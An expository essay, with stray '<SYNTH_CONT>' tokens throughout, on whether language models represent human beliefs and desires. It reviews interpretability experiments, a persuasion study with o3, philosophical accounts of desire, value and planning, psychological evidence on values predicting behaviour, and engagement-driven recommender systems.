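Language models learn about people from text and have no component designed to represent preferences. To find out what they represent, researchers often use a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read some fact from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains the fact in some form, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the model's answers change in the right way.

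In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested Mistral-7B, a small language model, on short stories. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces it with almond milk. Noor either sees this happen or doesn't. They gave the model the story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and trained probes to read from the model's internal activity whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

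Researchers trained a separate probe for each attention head, a small component that moves information between words. Probes on many heads could tell what was true. On most heads, they did no better than chance at telling what the character believed, but on a group of heads in the middle of the model, they were right over 80% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activity of the most informative heads in various directions while the model answered two-choice questions about what characters believed.

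| Direction of the push | Correct when the character saw the change | Correct when the character missed it |
|---|---|---|
| No push | 95% | 33% |
| Random | 97% | 33% |
| "The character believes this" | 96% | 30% |
| "The character believes this, but it is false" | 85% | 66% |

The third row shows why decoding isn't enough. Probes could read the character's belief from these heads, but pushing the heads towards that belief made almost no difference to the answers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model's strong signal about what was actually true overpowered the push. The push in the last row, which also weakened that signal, had a large effect. The share of stories for which the model got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%, so the push didn't simply make it favour one kind of answer.

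The same push raised accuracy from 30% to 40% on questions about what a character with a false belief would do next. These questions are closer to the predictions Dennett had in mind. So the direction affects predictions of behaviour, but even with the push the model did worse than it would have by guessing.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the process in more detail, mainly in Llama-3-70B, a close relative of the model behind Centaur. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers ran the model on two related stories, copied part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as their theory predicted.

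Suppose the correct answer in the original story is coffee, the second drink mentioned, and in the other story it is tea, the first drink mentioned. Copying the activity from a late stage of processing changed the answer from coffee to tea in all 80 cases tested. Copying it from a somewhat earlier stage changed the answer to beer, the first drink mentioned in the original story. At that stage, the model apparently represented something like "the first drink" and had not yet retrieved which drink that was.

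The model also kept track of what the characters could see. At first it answered "unknown" when asked about a drink that a character hadn't seen anyone pour. The story included a sentence saying that she couldn't see the other character. Prakash and colleagues replaced the model's internal activity for that sentence with activity from a story in which she could see the other character. The model then answered as if she knew what the drink was.

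This is much stronger evidence of representation than a successful probe, because the experimenters could predict which wrong answer a particular change would produce. The evidence is narrow, though, because they used only stories that the model had already answered correctly and asked it directly what a character believed. The process they found also seems to be a general way of tracking which things go together, so a model might use it just as readily to track which key opens which door.

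The representations are also rather fragile. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Bortoletto and colleagues found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions represent beliefs better. But the representations of what other people believe changed with the wording of the prompt, even when it should have made no difference, whereas representations of what was true were fairly stable. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes of models that process video also found representations of what characters in a grid world believe.

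These experiments concern beliefs, and the evidence about desires is thinner. *CoSToM* (2026) describes a way to look for desires using two copies of the same language model. One copy reads a conversation, and the researchers transfer its internal activity at a chosen layer to the other copy, which then answers questions about what the speakers believe, want and intend. A correct answer about what a speaker wants shows that the activity held enough information to work it out. But the second copy may have done that work, so on this test alone, the desire might only be derivable from the first copy's activity rather than already represented in it.

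People also tend to mention their desires openly in stories and conversations, so a probe for desires may only detect words that signal them. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), a study of whether language models represent what a speaker is trying to communicate, guards against this by comparing its probe with a classifier given only which words occur, and by testing the probe on phrasings left out of its training. Its main claim is that models represent a speaker's intention more reliably than they act on it. If that is right, finding that a model represents a desire is poor evidence that the representation will affect what the model does.

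### Putting a desire to use

Persuasion tests availability, since a persuader has to choose what to tell someone based on what she wants. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. The persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. In one scenario, each proposal affected the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target liked some of these things, disliked or didn't care about others, and didn't know four of the nine facts about what the proposals would do.

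Moore and colleagues designed the puzzles so that the persuader could win only by revealing two particular facts and withholding others. If the persuader revealed nothing, the target kept its original choice, and if it revealed everything, the target chose a different wrong proposal. The first target was a simple bot that always chose the best proposal given its likes and what it knew. It answered questions honestly but never volunteered information.

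When the screen showed what the bot liked and knew, o3 succeeded in 65% of games and human persuaders in 22%. When the persuaders had to ask for this information, o3 succeeded in 6% and the humans in 29%. Moore and colleagues estimated that someone revealing facts at random would succeed in at most about 10%.

So o3 could use a desire in its planning once someone told it what the desire was, which the imagined satnav couldn't do. It was much worse at finding out what the bot wanted and then acting on the answer. It asked fewer questions than the humans (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may only associate certain mental states with certain behaviour, without treating them as causes it can act on. They accept that it might instead have trouble with long plans, keeping track of what it had learned, or such an unhelpful conversation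 partner. Newer models might also do better.

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues replaced the bot with people and told them what to like and dislike. Without seeing these preferences, o3 now succeeded in 51% of games and human persuaders in 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet o3 asked almost no questions, and the researchers calculated that it would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of the same conversations. The people were more cooperative than the bot. They sometimes volunteered what they wanted, and they may have chosen the persuader's proposal when it left them no worse off. A system's success in influencing people is therefore weak evidence that it has worked out what they want.

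## Momentary wants, stable desires and reflective values

In Moore and colleagues' second experiment, the targets wanted what the researchers had told them to want, and only for as long as the game lasted. Many ordinary desires last far longer, and people approve of some of their own desires more than others. According to line 4 of the argument, predicting people well across situations and over time also requires ascribing stable desires and reflective values to them. Philosophers have distinguished several kinds of desire, mostly to explain free will, responsibility or the nature of value, but the distinctions also affect what we should expect people to do.

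### Desires in the back of the mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls a desire occurrent if it is playing some role in a person's mind at the moment, and standing if it isn't. If Nora wants a cup of tea, she is probably thinking about it. Ben may want new skates for two or three months before he gets any, and for most of that time his desire is a standing one. People don't always act on their occurrent desires. Someone who gets up to make breakfast may still be longing to stay in bed.

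A momentary want is an occurrent desire for something near at hand. A stable desire can be standing at one time and occurrent at another. Ben's desire for skates, for example, is occurrent when he walks past a sports shop but only standing when he has lunch with a friend who has no interest in skating. A predictor that tracked only occurrent desires would treat Ben and his friend alike at lunch, and it couldn't foresee that only Ben would leave early if somebody mentioned a sale on skates.

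Some philosophers think standing desires are only dispositions to have desires, not real desires themselves. The usual reply is that standing desires explain things, such as why Nora notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen. A predictor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because either way there is a lasting fact about Ben that the predictor has to remember through lunch.

Treating a desire as stable can also make a description simpler. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a parent does more for their child, Cecilia, when awake and cheerful than when sleepy and low, but doesn't seem to want Cecilia's welfare any less on the bad days. A predictor that measured the desire again each morning would find that it rose and fell with the parent's sleep. It could instead hold the desire constant and add a rule that tired people do less about what they want, which would also help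 predict other people.

### Means and ends

A person desires something intrinsically if she wants it at least partly for its own sake, and instrumentally if she wants it only as a means to something else. It is often hard to tell which kind of desire she has until the thing stops working as a means.

Suppose two planning officials, Kate and Leo, have refused every bribe they have been offered. Leo refuses because he is afraid of losing his job, and Kate because she wants to be honest. As long as bribery is risky, "doesn't take bribes" correctly predicts what both will do. If a developer offers an untraceable bribe, we should expect Leo to take it and Kate to refuse. For Kate, refusing is an instance of being honest rather than strictly a means to it. Philosophers call her desire to refuse a realizer desire.

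Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, uses a legal example to make a similar point. Discussing AI systems that would learn what people value and act on it, he objects to describing people only by which options they prefer. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. Once aeroplanes were invented, that rule would have made every transcontinental flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because landowners lost little and new kinds of travel became possible. Predicting that people would accept the change would have required knowing why they preferred the old rule, not only that they did.

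### Wanting not to want

Harry Frankfurt introduced second-order desires in 1971 to explain what separates persons from other creatures that want things. He was mainly interested in people who want a particular desire to move them to act, and he called this want a second-order volition.

Frankfurt illustrates this with drug addicts who have the same physical craving and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. The willing addict is delighted with his, and would try to renew it if it began to fade. Frankfurt calls an addict a wanton if he doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

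We can treat these men alike when predicting whether they will take the drug today. But if a doctor offered each of them a pill that would end the craving for good, the unwilling addict would swallow it and the willing addict would refuse. The wanton's answer would presumably depend on what else he happened to want, such as getting out of the doctor's office quickly.

Wanting to want something is different from wanting it weakly. Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats addicts and would like to know what their craving feels like. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he may arrange things so that he can't. A predictor that treated this second-order desire as a mild desire for the drug would predict his behavior wrongly.

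Many second-order desires add little to our predictions, however. The encyclopedia describes someone who wants to shout at a drunk in the street but wants not to act on that desire, because the drunk might throw rocks at his window. We can predict that he will keep quiet from his concern for the window and his belief about the drunk. Similarly, an addict may want to lose his craving only because the drug is expensive, and would no longer want a pill to remove it if the drug became free. Under Dennett's rule of economy, we should ascribe a second-order desire in such cases only if it explains something that the simpler desires don't.

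### Wanting and valuing

Gary Watson thought that Frankfurt had divided desires in the wrong place. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) distinguishes between wanting something and valuing it. One of his examples is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no good at all in hurting his opponent, not even a good that other considerations outweigh. More often, people do value what they want, but want it more strongly than they think it deserves. So "what she most wants" can mean either what she desires most strongly or what she ranks highest.

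Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would say define a good, fulfilling and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. He admits that a coherent plan of life is something of a fiction for most people, but he thinks we all have some fairly long-term aims and some principles we are willing to defend. People already hold these values, which may differ from what they would value if they knew all the facts and could reflect on them perfectly. Those idealized values don't help anyone predict what people will do unless people actually come to hold them.

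Regret is hard to predict without this distinction. If the squash player does hit his opponent, he gets what he most strongly wanted. A predictor that knew only about this desire would expect him to be pleased, while one that also knew his values would expect him to apologise and perhaps offer to pay for any dental treatment. Watson also points out that a desire can temporarily affect a person's judgement, so that while she has it, and only then, she thinks its object is worth pursuing. Once she has cooled down, she will probably regret its influence and think she should guard against such desires in future.

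The distinction also affects how people treat their own desires. Watson imagines a man who believes his sexual desires are the work of the devil, and compares him with a celibate who sees some value in sex but more in abstinence. They may live in much the same way for years, but the man who blames the devil has a reason to get rid of his desires by any means that works, including tranquillisers and cold showers. The celibate thinks he is giving up something good, so he has less reason to want a cure.

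Watson objects, against Frankfurt, that second-order desires are only more desires. If a man has a craving and a wish to be free of it, we can still ask why the wish is any more his own than the craving, and he might not care which of his second-order desires wins. Frankfurt answers that a person can commit himself so decisively to a desire that no further question arises, but Watson thinks this is arbitrary. Scanlon observes that in his later work, Frankfurt puts more emphasis on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with her higher-order desires.

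Watson thinks that people usually ask themselves which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires should move them. They often come to value something they have never wanted, and only then begin to want it. Suppose a woman who has never thought about fostering reads about a shortage of foster parents and decides it would be a good thing to do. Someone predicting her behavior from a list of her existing desires, whether first-order or second-order, could easily miss this, and would have a better chance if they knew what she considers worthwhile.

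Second-order desires are again central in David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989). Roughly, Lewis holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, and that to value something is to desire to desire it. A predictor needs to know only what people actually value, so it can ignore the ideal conditions, which are part of Lewis's account of what is valuable.

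Lewis's account is most useful for predicting how people try to change themselves. Suppose a man feels very little for his new stepdaughter but wants to love her. That desire gives us reason to expect him to spend his Saturdays at her football matches, even though his present feelings do not. According to the encyclopedia, Lewis's account requires the desire to be intrinsic. If the man only wants to love the girl so that his wife will stop complaining, he may stop going to the matches once the complaints end.

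A value might also be a belief rather than any kind of desire. In Smith, Lewis and Johnston's symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), Michael Smith sets out three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent: someone who judges an act to be right is expressing a belief, anyone who makes this judgement must have some motive to do the act, and motives consist partly of desires. The second claim is the important one for predicting people. If it is true, we can expect a person's judgements of value to have some influence on her conduct, whether we classify them as beliefs or desires. If it is false, she might sincerely judge that she ought to give to charity but feel no inclination to do so, and her judgement would be less useful for predicting what she does.

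Watson says that if someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value, that would count against its being one of her values. So values must make some difference to what people are inclined to do, though this doesn't establish how large the difference is.

### Plans and promises

A predictor that knew all of someone's values might still not know what she will do, because values can conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, supposes that the man can't rank one value above the other. He decides to stay, and later decides to fight instead. Both decisions fit something he values, so we can't predict from his values alone where he will be next week, and his latest decision is much better evidence.

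Michael Bratman thinks that decisions like this matter because people are planning agents. A plan settles a question so the person doesn't have to keep reopening it. It also raises new questions about how to carry it out, and it rules out options that don't fit. Bratman gives the example of someone who expects to be short of time at an interview and decides beforehand how to answer certain questions. Her desire to do well is compatible with many answers, but her plan specifies one. Plans also have levels, so a student may switch from criminal law to tort law without giving up her plan to get a law degree. A predictor should therefore usually be more confident about the degree than about the courses.

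A review of Bratman's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a policy as a general plan for a certain kind of situation, such as never drinking before driving. Bratman also includes policies about how much weight to give different considerations. He doesn't think every intention expresses what a person stands for, since people sometimes form intentions against their better judgement and feel alienated from what they then do. He gives a special role to "self-governing policies", which help make someone the same person over time. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he connects planning with two other features of adult life, reflecting on our motives and seeing ourselves as agents who persist through long projects.

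A predictor who ignores people's plans may wrongly expect them to break a promise when something more appealing comes up. Suppose Ruth promises in May to help her brother move house on a Saturday in July. That morning, a friend offers her a ticket to a match she has longed to see. If we consider only what she feels like doing, we will expect her to go to the match. But we will expect her to help her brother if we know that she planned her summer around the move and has a policy of keeping her promises. Knowing her plan also helps us predict what she does in June, such as turning down a holiday that would overlap with the move.

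Precommitment is a more extreme case. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he expects the sirens' song to make him want to steer towards them. A predictor must ascribe this plan to him to foresee that he will be tied up, and must also ascribe the later desire to foresee that he will struggle against the ropes. Bratman says that Ulysses successfully manages himself but doesn't govern himself while the sirens sing, because the ropes prevent it.

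Bratman's theory is about what it takes to govern one's own life, and it doesn't cover how often people stick to their plans. But if they often do, line 4 is incomplete, because two people with the same stable desires and reflective values may have made different plans, and a good predictor would need to know those plans too.

### Drinking tonight and joining a clinic

Values may still add nothing to a prediction of what someone will do next. Suppose a predictor already knows everything a man wants at this moment, how strongly he wants it, and what situation he is in. His values may have produced some of those wants, but if they affect his next act only through his wants, learning his values will not change the prediction. In philosophers' terms, his wants screen off his values. Similarly, someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about a coming storm from a barometer.

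In symbols, the claim about the next act is

$$P(A_1\mid W_1,S_1,V)=P(A_1\mid W_1,S_1)$$

Here $A_1$ is what the man does now, $W_1$ is what he wants now, $S_1$ is his present situation, and $V$ is his values. For something he does later, $A_2$, the predictor doesn't yet know his wants and situation at that time, $W_2$ and $S_2$. It has to consider each possibility and weight it by how likely it is:

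$$P(A_2\mid W_1,S_1,V)=\sum_{W_2,\,S_2}P(A_2\mid W_2,S_2)\;P(W_2,S_2\mid W_1,S_1,V)$$

The first factor on the right does not depend on his values, but the second does. His values can affect both what he will want later and what situation he will be in, since people who disapprove of one of their own desires often arrange their lives to avoid it.

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose two equally large groups of drinkers have equally strong cravings, but people in one group are content with their craving and people in the other disown it. Everyone has a 90% chance of drinking tonight. Over the coming year, a contented drinker has a 2% chance of joining a clinic, and a drinker who disowns the craving has a 40% chance. A year from now, people who have joined drink on 30% of nights, and everyone else still drinks on 90%.

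| | Drinks tonight | Joins the clinic | Drinks on a given night a year from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content with the craving | 90% | 2% | 89% |
| Disowns the craving | 90% | 40% | 66% |
| Bits saved by knowing the group | 0 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The 0.19 figure is roughly how many bits of uncertainty are removed by learning which group someone is in. Without that information, a predictor has to give everyone a 21% chance of joining, which leaves about 0.74 bits of uncertainty. With it, the uncertainty is 0.14 bits for a contented drinker and 0.97 for one who disowns the craving, which averages 0.56.

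The first and last columns both concern whether someone drinks on a given night. Knowing her group doesn't help predict whether she will drink tonight, but it helps a little to predict whether she will drink on a night next year, because by then some of those who disown their craving will have done something about it. So premise 4 could be false for short forecasts and true for long ones. The example can't show that the premise is true of real drinkers, since the size of the effect comes entirely from the invented numbers.

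How convincing the screening-off argument is depends on what counts as a present want. If it means the desire a person acts on, then knowing it is nearly the same as knowing the act, so nothing else adds much. If it means only the craving, the argument fails for anyone who sometimes follows their better judgement instead, because two people with equally strong cravings may behave differently. The argument is most plausible when present wants include all of a person's current motivations, such as an unwilling addict's wish to refrain. But a predictor that knows about this wish already knows one effect of the addict's values.

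Predictors also rarely know exactly what someone wants at the moment. A host offering wine to a guest can't see whether she would like any. If he knows that she has valued sobriety for ten years, he can guess that she will refuse. Her values help him predict what she will do because they are evidence of what she wants now.

Long forecasts would still depend on values even if we used MacDermott and colleagues' theorem to replace a drinker's distant goal with one about tomorrow. To work out the nearer goal, we would have to know that sobriety next year is what matters to her, and we would need a new nearer goal every day.

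### Doing without values

The calculation about the clinic would give the same result if the groups differed in something other than their values. If one group lived next door to the clinic and the other a hundred miles away, the same probabilities would still give 0.19 bits. A predictor needs some lasting fact about each person, but a critic of line 4 can say that a stable disposition would be enough.

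Watson gives an example that helps this critic. He describes a man whose upbringing left him averse to divorce, although he no longer sees any justification for staying married. The man may say that divorce is wicked and feel guilty if he gets one. Watson argues that this aversion is not a value, because it doesn't depend on what the man now judges to be good. Yet someone who knew about the aversion could predict for decades that he would stay married, and that he would feel guilty if he didn't.

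Another person, a woman, might stay married because she believes in marriage. If we only want to predict whether she or the man will divorce, ascribing the same disposition to both works equally well. But if each has an unhappily married daughter who asks for advice, the man may well tell his daughter to leave, since he sees no good reason for her to stay, while the woman will probably encourage hers to try again. He might also see a therapist about his feelings, whereas she wouldn't think hers needed treatment. So the difference between a disposition and a value can matter for prediction, but only if we have to predict more of their behavior than whether they divorce.

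The critic can add further dispositions, such as a tendency to advise daughters against divorce, but Bennett's unity condition applies here too. It is simpler to ascribe the value if the woman's advice, her donations to a marriage counselling charity and her efforts to reconcile after quarrels have little in common except that they serve something she cares about. If she shows her belief in marriage only by staying married, the disposition to stay married is enough.

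Another suggestion is that a predictor needs only what people say they value. We could ask the drinkers whether they wish they didn't have the craving, and use their answers without deciding whether to believe them. How well this works depends on how closely their answers match their attitudes. Suppose that 80% of the people in each group answer truthfully, and that their answers are connected with joining the clinic only through their actual attitudes. The answers then save about 0.06 bits, less than a third of what knowing the group would save. If 95% answer truthfully, the saving is about 0.14 bits. On these assumptions, knowing the answers can never be more useful than knowing the attitudes.

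The assumption that answers have no other connection with joining is often false, because saying something can give a person a new reason to act on it, as it did for Dennett's diner. A drinker who is content with his craving might tell his wife that he hates it, and then join the clinic so that she doesn't find out he was lying. His statement predicts his behaviour better than his values do, partly because of other things he wants, including his wife's good opinion.

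A predictor that relies on what people say also has to decide which statements to trust. If desires temporarily colour people's judgements, as Watson suggests, a man may declare in the pub that drinking is the best thing in his life and say the opposite at breakfast. Watson would trust the breakfast statement, made in a cooler moment, as the guide to what he values. A predictor could also favour that statement without any idea of values, by noticing that what people say at breakfast better predicts whether they will join a clinic. What the man says in the pub may better predict whether he will order another drink.

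## How much people's values help to predict what they do

We can't tell in advance which real drinkers disown their craving and which are content with it, so psychologists studying whether values predict behavior usually begin by asking people what they value.

Many studies use questionnaires by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations and guide people's lives. He distinguishes ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (towards people one knows) and universalism (towards everyone, and nature). In one questionnaire, people rate how important various things are as guiding principles in their lives. In the other, they read short descriptions of people, such as a man who thinks it is important to be rich, and rate how similar they are to each person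 described.

Neither questionnaire cleanly separates reflective values from stable desires. A man who wishes he cared less about money may still see himself in the description of someone who wants to be rich. He would score high on power, although by Watson's standard he may want wealth without valuing it. The question about guiding principles comes closer to measuring values in Watson's sense, but it relies on people knowing and admitting what guides them.

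### What people did last year

Researchers testing whether values are linked to behaviour have often chosen acts they expected to express a particular value. Some descriptions of these acts included the motive, such as doing risky things "for the thrill of it" or buying luxury clothes so that other people will notice. Two women may ski down the same slope equally often, but the one who values excitement is more likely to say she does it for the thrill, so part of the link between value and act comes from the wording.

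In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) avoided this by using a list of 209 everyday acts that nobody had chosen with values in mind. They asked 703 people in Poland how often they had done each in the past year. About two weeks later, the same people completed a values questionnaire that divides Schwartz's ten values into 19.

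The table shows some of the correlations, after allowing for age and gender. A correlation of 0 means that the value and the act have no linear connection, and 1 means that one rises exactly in step with the other. The last column converts each correlation $r$ into the chance that someone above average on the value is also above average on the act, which would be 50% if the two were unrelated. These percentages are rough, because the formula used, $\tfrac12+\arcsin(r)/\pi$, is exact only if both follow a joint bell curve, and answers about everyday acts don't quite do so.

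| Value | Act | Correlation | Chance that both are above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Followed a religious programme on radio or TV | 0.37 | 62% |
| Independent thought | Bought a book | 0.32 | 60% |
| Pleasure | Got drunk | 0.26 | 58% |
| Protecting nature | Changed a habit to help the environment | 0.25 | 58% |
| Equality and justice | Gave money to charity | 0.05 | 52% |

Apart from the last row, these are among the strongest connections in the study, and most of the others were quite weak. The highest correlation between caring for friends and family and any act in the published table was 0.12, for writing poetry.

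Values predict totals better than single acts, because the accidents that affect each act partly cancel out. If a value has a correlation of $r$ with each of $k$ acts, and the acts have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, its correlation with their total is

$$R=\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

With $r$ and $\rho$ both at 0.1, the correlation rises from 0.10 for one act to 0.23 for ten and 0.30 for a hundred. It can't rise above 0.32, however many acts we add. This is one reason to expect values to help more in predicting what someone does over a year than what she does in one evening.

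Skimina and colleagues found stronger connections when they combined acts. For each value, they added up the ten acts most closely connected with it, and the correlations between the values and these totals ranged from 0.25 to 0.45, averaging 0.32. But they picked the ten acts using the same 703 people, which inflates the result. If none of the 209 acts had any real connection with a value, the ten strongest would still each have a correlation of about 0.09 with it by chance, and if those ten were unrelated to one another, their total would have a correlation of about 0.28. The individual correlations are mostly too large to be explained by chance alone, so values probably have some connection with everyday conduct, but 0.32 is likely an overestimate.

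The study could also underestimate how useful values are. Skimina and colleagues cite a suggestion by Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues that people may do the same thing for opposite reasons. One donor may give to charity because she cares about equality, and another because he wants his name on a plaque. Such differences would bring the average correlation closer to zero, even though each donor's values explain the gift. Someone who knew which charities publish their donors' names could still use those values to guess who will give to which.

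Some values are much more closely related to behaviour than others. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) reports three studies in which stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the acts that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to theirs, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Bardi and Schwartz suspect that social norms explain much of the difference. For example, nearly everyone is under pressure to help a sick relative, even people who don't care much about helping, but there is no such pressure to go skydiving. If so, knowing people's values helps most in predicting what they do when norms leave them free to choose.

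A value may also need to matter a lot to someone before it affects what she does. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues note that earlier research usually finds weak to moderate connections between values and behavior. They propose that the connection is stronger among people who consider the value more important. If so, moving from "not important" to "slightly important" may change behavior very little, and an average over everyone will hide the stronger connection among people who care a lot about the value.

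### Money, votes and protest

People may misremember their year, or describe it in a way that fits how they see themselves. One of Schwartz's studies avoids this problem because he observed what people did. He had 90 participants in Israel complete a values questionnaire and then divide money between themselves and an unidentified member of their group. The cooperative choice was to give up the equivalent of about 20 cents so that the other person received 80 cents.

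Valuing benevolence had a correlation of 0.38 with cooperating, and valuing power had a correlation of −0.37. Schwartz then divided people by whether they scored above or below the middle on each value. Among those high on benevolence and low on power, 87% cooperated, compared with only 35% to 43% in the other three groups. So people who valued both helping others and having power over them were about as likely to cooperate as people who valued neither, and someone predicting from benevolence alone would miss this.

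If the four groups were the same size, about half of all participants cooperated. A guess that ignored people's values would then be right only about half the time, and knowing each person's group could raise that to about two-thirds. That is a large improvement for a questionnaire, but each group had only about 20 people, and the sums at stake were tiny.

Schwartz also describes a study of 2,849 adults from the Rome area, who said which coalition they had voted for in the 2001 Italian election. After allowing for gender, age, income and education, voting for the centre-right correlated at 0.20 with valuing security and at −0.28 with valuing universalism. The background variables predicted the vote poorly, each correlating with it at less than 0.08. Values also explained almost three times as much of the variation in votes as the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness,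 emotional stability and openness).

Similarly, among 1,244 people in France, valuing universalism had a correlation of 0.28 with political activism, which fell only to 0.26 after allowing for age, gender, education, income and marital status. These two studies are good evidence that knowing people's values helps to predict what they do, even when we already know demographic facts about them. They are weaker evidence that values can forecast behaviour, because the Italians reported a vote they had already cast. Universalism also includes concern for equality and social justice, so a question about it is partly a question about politics. We could presumably predict an Italian participant's next vote even better by asking how she voted last time.

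These correlations also don't show that the values produced the behaviour. Schwartz reports that people tend to adapt their values to their circumstances, so that someone in a job with a lot of freedom comes to value independence more. His evidence that values affect behaviour comes from experiments by Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland, who found that reminding people of certain values changed their choices when those values were central to how they saw themselves. Other researchers have failed to replicate many experiments that used similarly subtle reminders, so I would not rely much on these. However, someone using values to predict behaviour doesn't need to show that the values cause it.

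### Habits and good intentions

Suppose Owen values his health and intends to cycle to work this week. We could use his values or his intention to predict whether he will, but how he got to work last week is probably a better guide than either.

Judith Ouellette and Wendy Wood's *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life* (1998) combined the results of many earlier studies to compare intentions and past behaviour as predictors of future behaviour. Past and future behaviour had an average correlation of 0.39. Ouellette and Wood then separated things people do daily or weekly in stable settings from things they do once or twice a year in changing ones. The figures below are regression weights, which indicate how much each factor adds to the prediction when the other is already taken into account.

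| Kind of behaviour | Past behaviour | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, in a stable setting | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Rare, in a changing setting | 0.12 | 0.62 |

Habit would explain this difference. After hundreds of mornings, Owen may be in his car before he has thought about cycling. If he moves to a new town, he will have to work out how to get to his new job, and his concern for his health could again affect the decision. But a strong effect of past behaviour doesn't show that values are irrelevant. If Owen's neighbour has cycled for ten years because she cares about the climate, her record already gives us much of the information we would get from knowing her values.

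Intentions also change more easily than behaviour. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that changed what people intended to do. On average, the experiments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but behaviour by only 0.36. The typical participant intended to do more than about 75% of the comparison group, but did more than about 64%. The effect on behaviour was smaller when people had little control over it or were likely to have formed a habit.

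The gap between intentions and behaviour helps explain why values correlate only modestly with what people do. In an earlier review, Sheeran found a correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour. If a value had a correlation of 0.3 with an intention and affected behaviour only through it, its correlation with the behaviour would be 0.3 × 0.53, or about 0.16. Predicting what someone will do from her values therefore also requires estimating how likely she is to carry out her intentions. In the terms used for reward functions and planners, this requires a reasonably accurate planner as well as a reward function.

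### Predicting the next click

Companies have spent a lot of money predicting choices where habits and impulses matter most. A social media platform might predict which video a user will watch next, whether she will reply to a post, or how long she will stay. It can check these predictions within seconds.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a user whose impulses conflict with her considered preferences. When an item appeals to her impulses, she keeps watching, whatever she thinks of it on reflection. Otherwise she uses her considered preferences to judge whether the next few items are likely to be worth her time. She also uses them to decide whether to use the platform at all.

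In an invented example, Mia opens an app for news of her friends, which she values at 6 points on reflection. She then watches videos, and each one subtracts 1 point for the time it takes. After each video, there is a chance $p$ that it pulls her on to the next. Otherwise she stops, so she watches an average of $1/(1-p)$ videos.

| Chance of being pulled on | Videos per visit | Value of a visit to Mia |
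|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | −4 |

A platform that tests these three versions will see Mia watch more each time. But in the last version, her visits are no longer worthwhile, and she will delete the app if she realises this. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a platform can steadily increase how much people use it until they suddenly quit. This can happen even if the people running the platform want only to benefit its users, because they observe only how much people watch.

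To predict whether Mia will watch another video, the platform needs only $p$, not the 6 points or the value of her time. The screening-off argument applies here. The omitted numbers become useful for predicting whether she will still have the app next month. Even then, if the platform has seen enough people leave, it might be able to use a rule instead, such as "people whose visits suddenly get much longer often leave". That rule would probably fail for a user whose visits got longer because her sister had started posting.

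In *The Inversion Problem* (2024), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, now with Jens Ludwig, argue that the same difficulty affects many other programs. Developers train a program to predict behaviour but hope to learn about a mental state behind it. For example, a program trained on radiologists' diagnoses may learn to predict what a tired radiologist will write at the end of a shift, although the hospital wants to know what she would conclude after careful thought. More data of the same kind would make the program better at predicting her mistakes. To infer her considered judgement, its developers need some account of how tiredness affects what she writes.

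Smitha Milli and colleagues studied Twitter's ranking system in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023, about 800 users rated the posts that the system had ranked highest for them and the latest posts from accounts they followed. They said how the posts made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like them.

Overall, users slightly preferred the posts that Twitter had chosen, so predicted engagement was some guide to what they said they wanted. But among political posts, they preferred the ones Twitter had not chosen. Of the political posts that Twitter ranked highest, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, the posts expressed less anger and less hostility towards political opponents. However,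 this ranking may also have shown people fewer posts from the other side.

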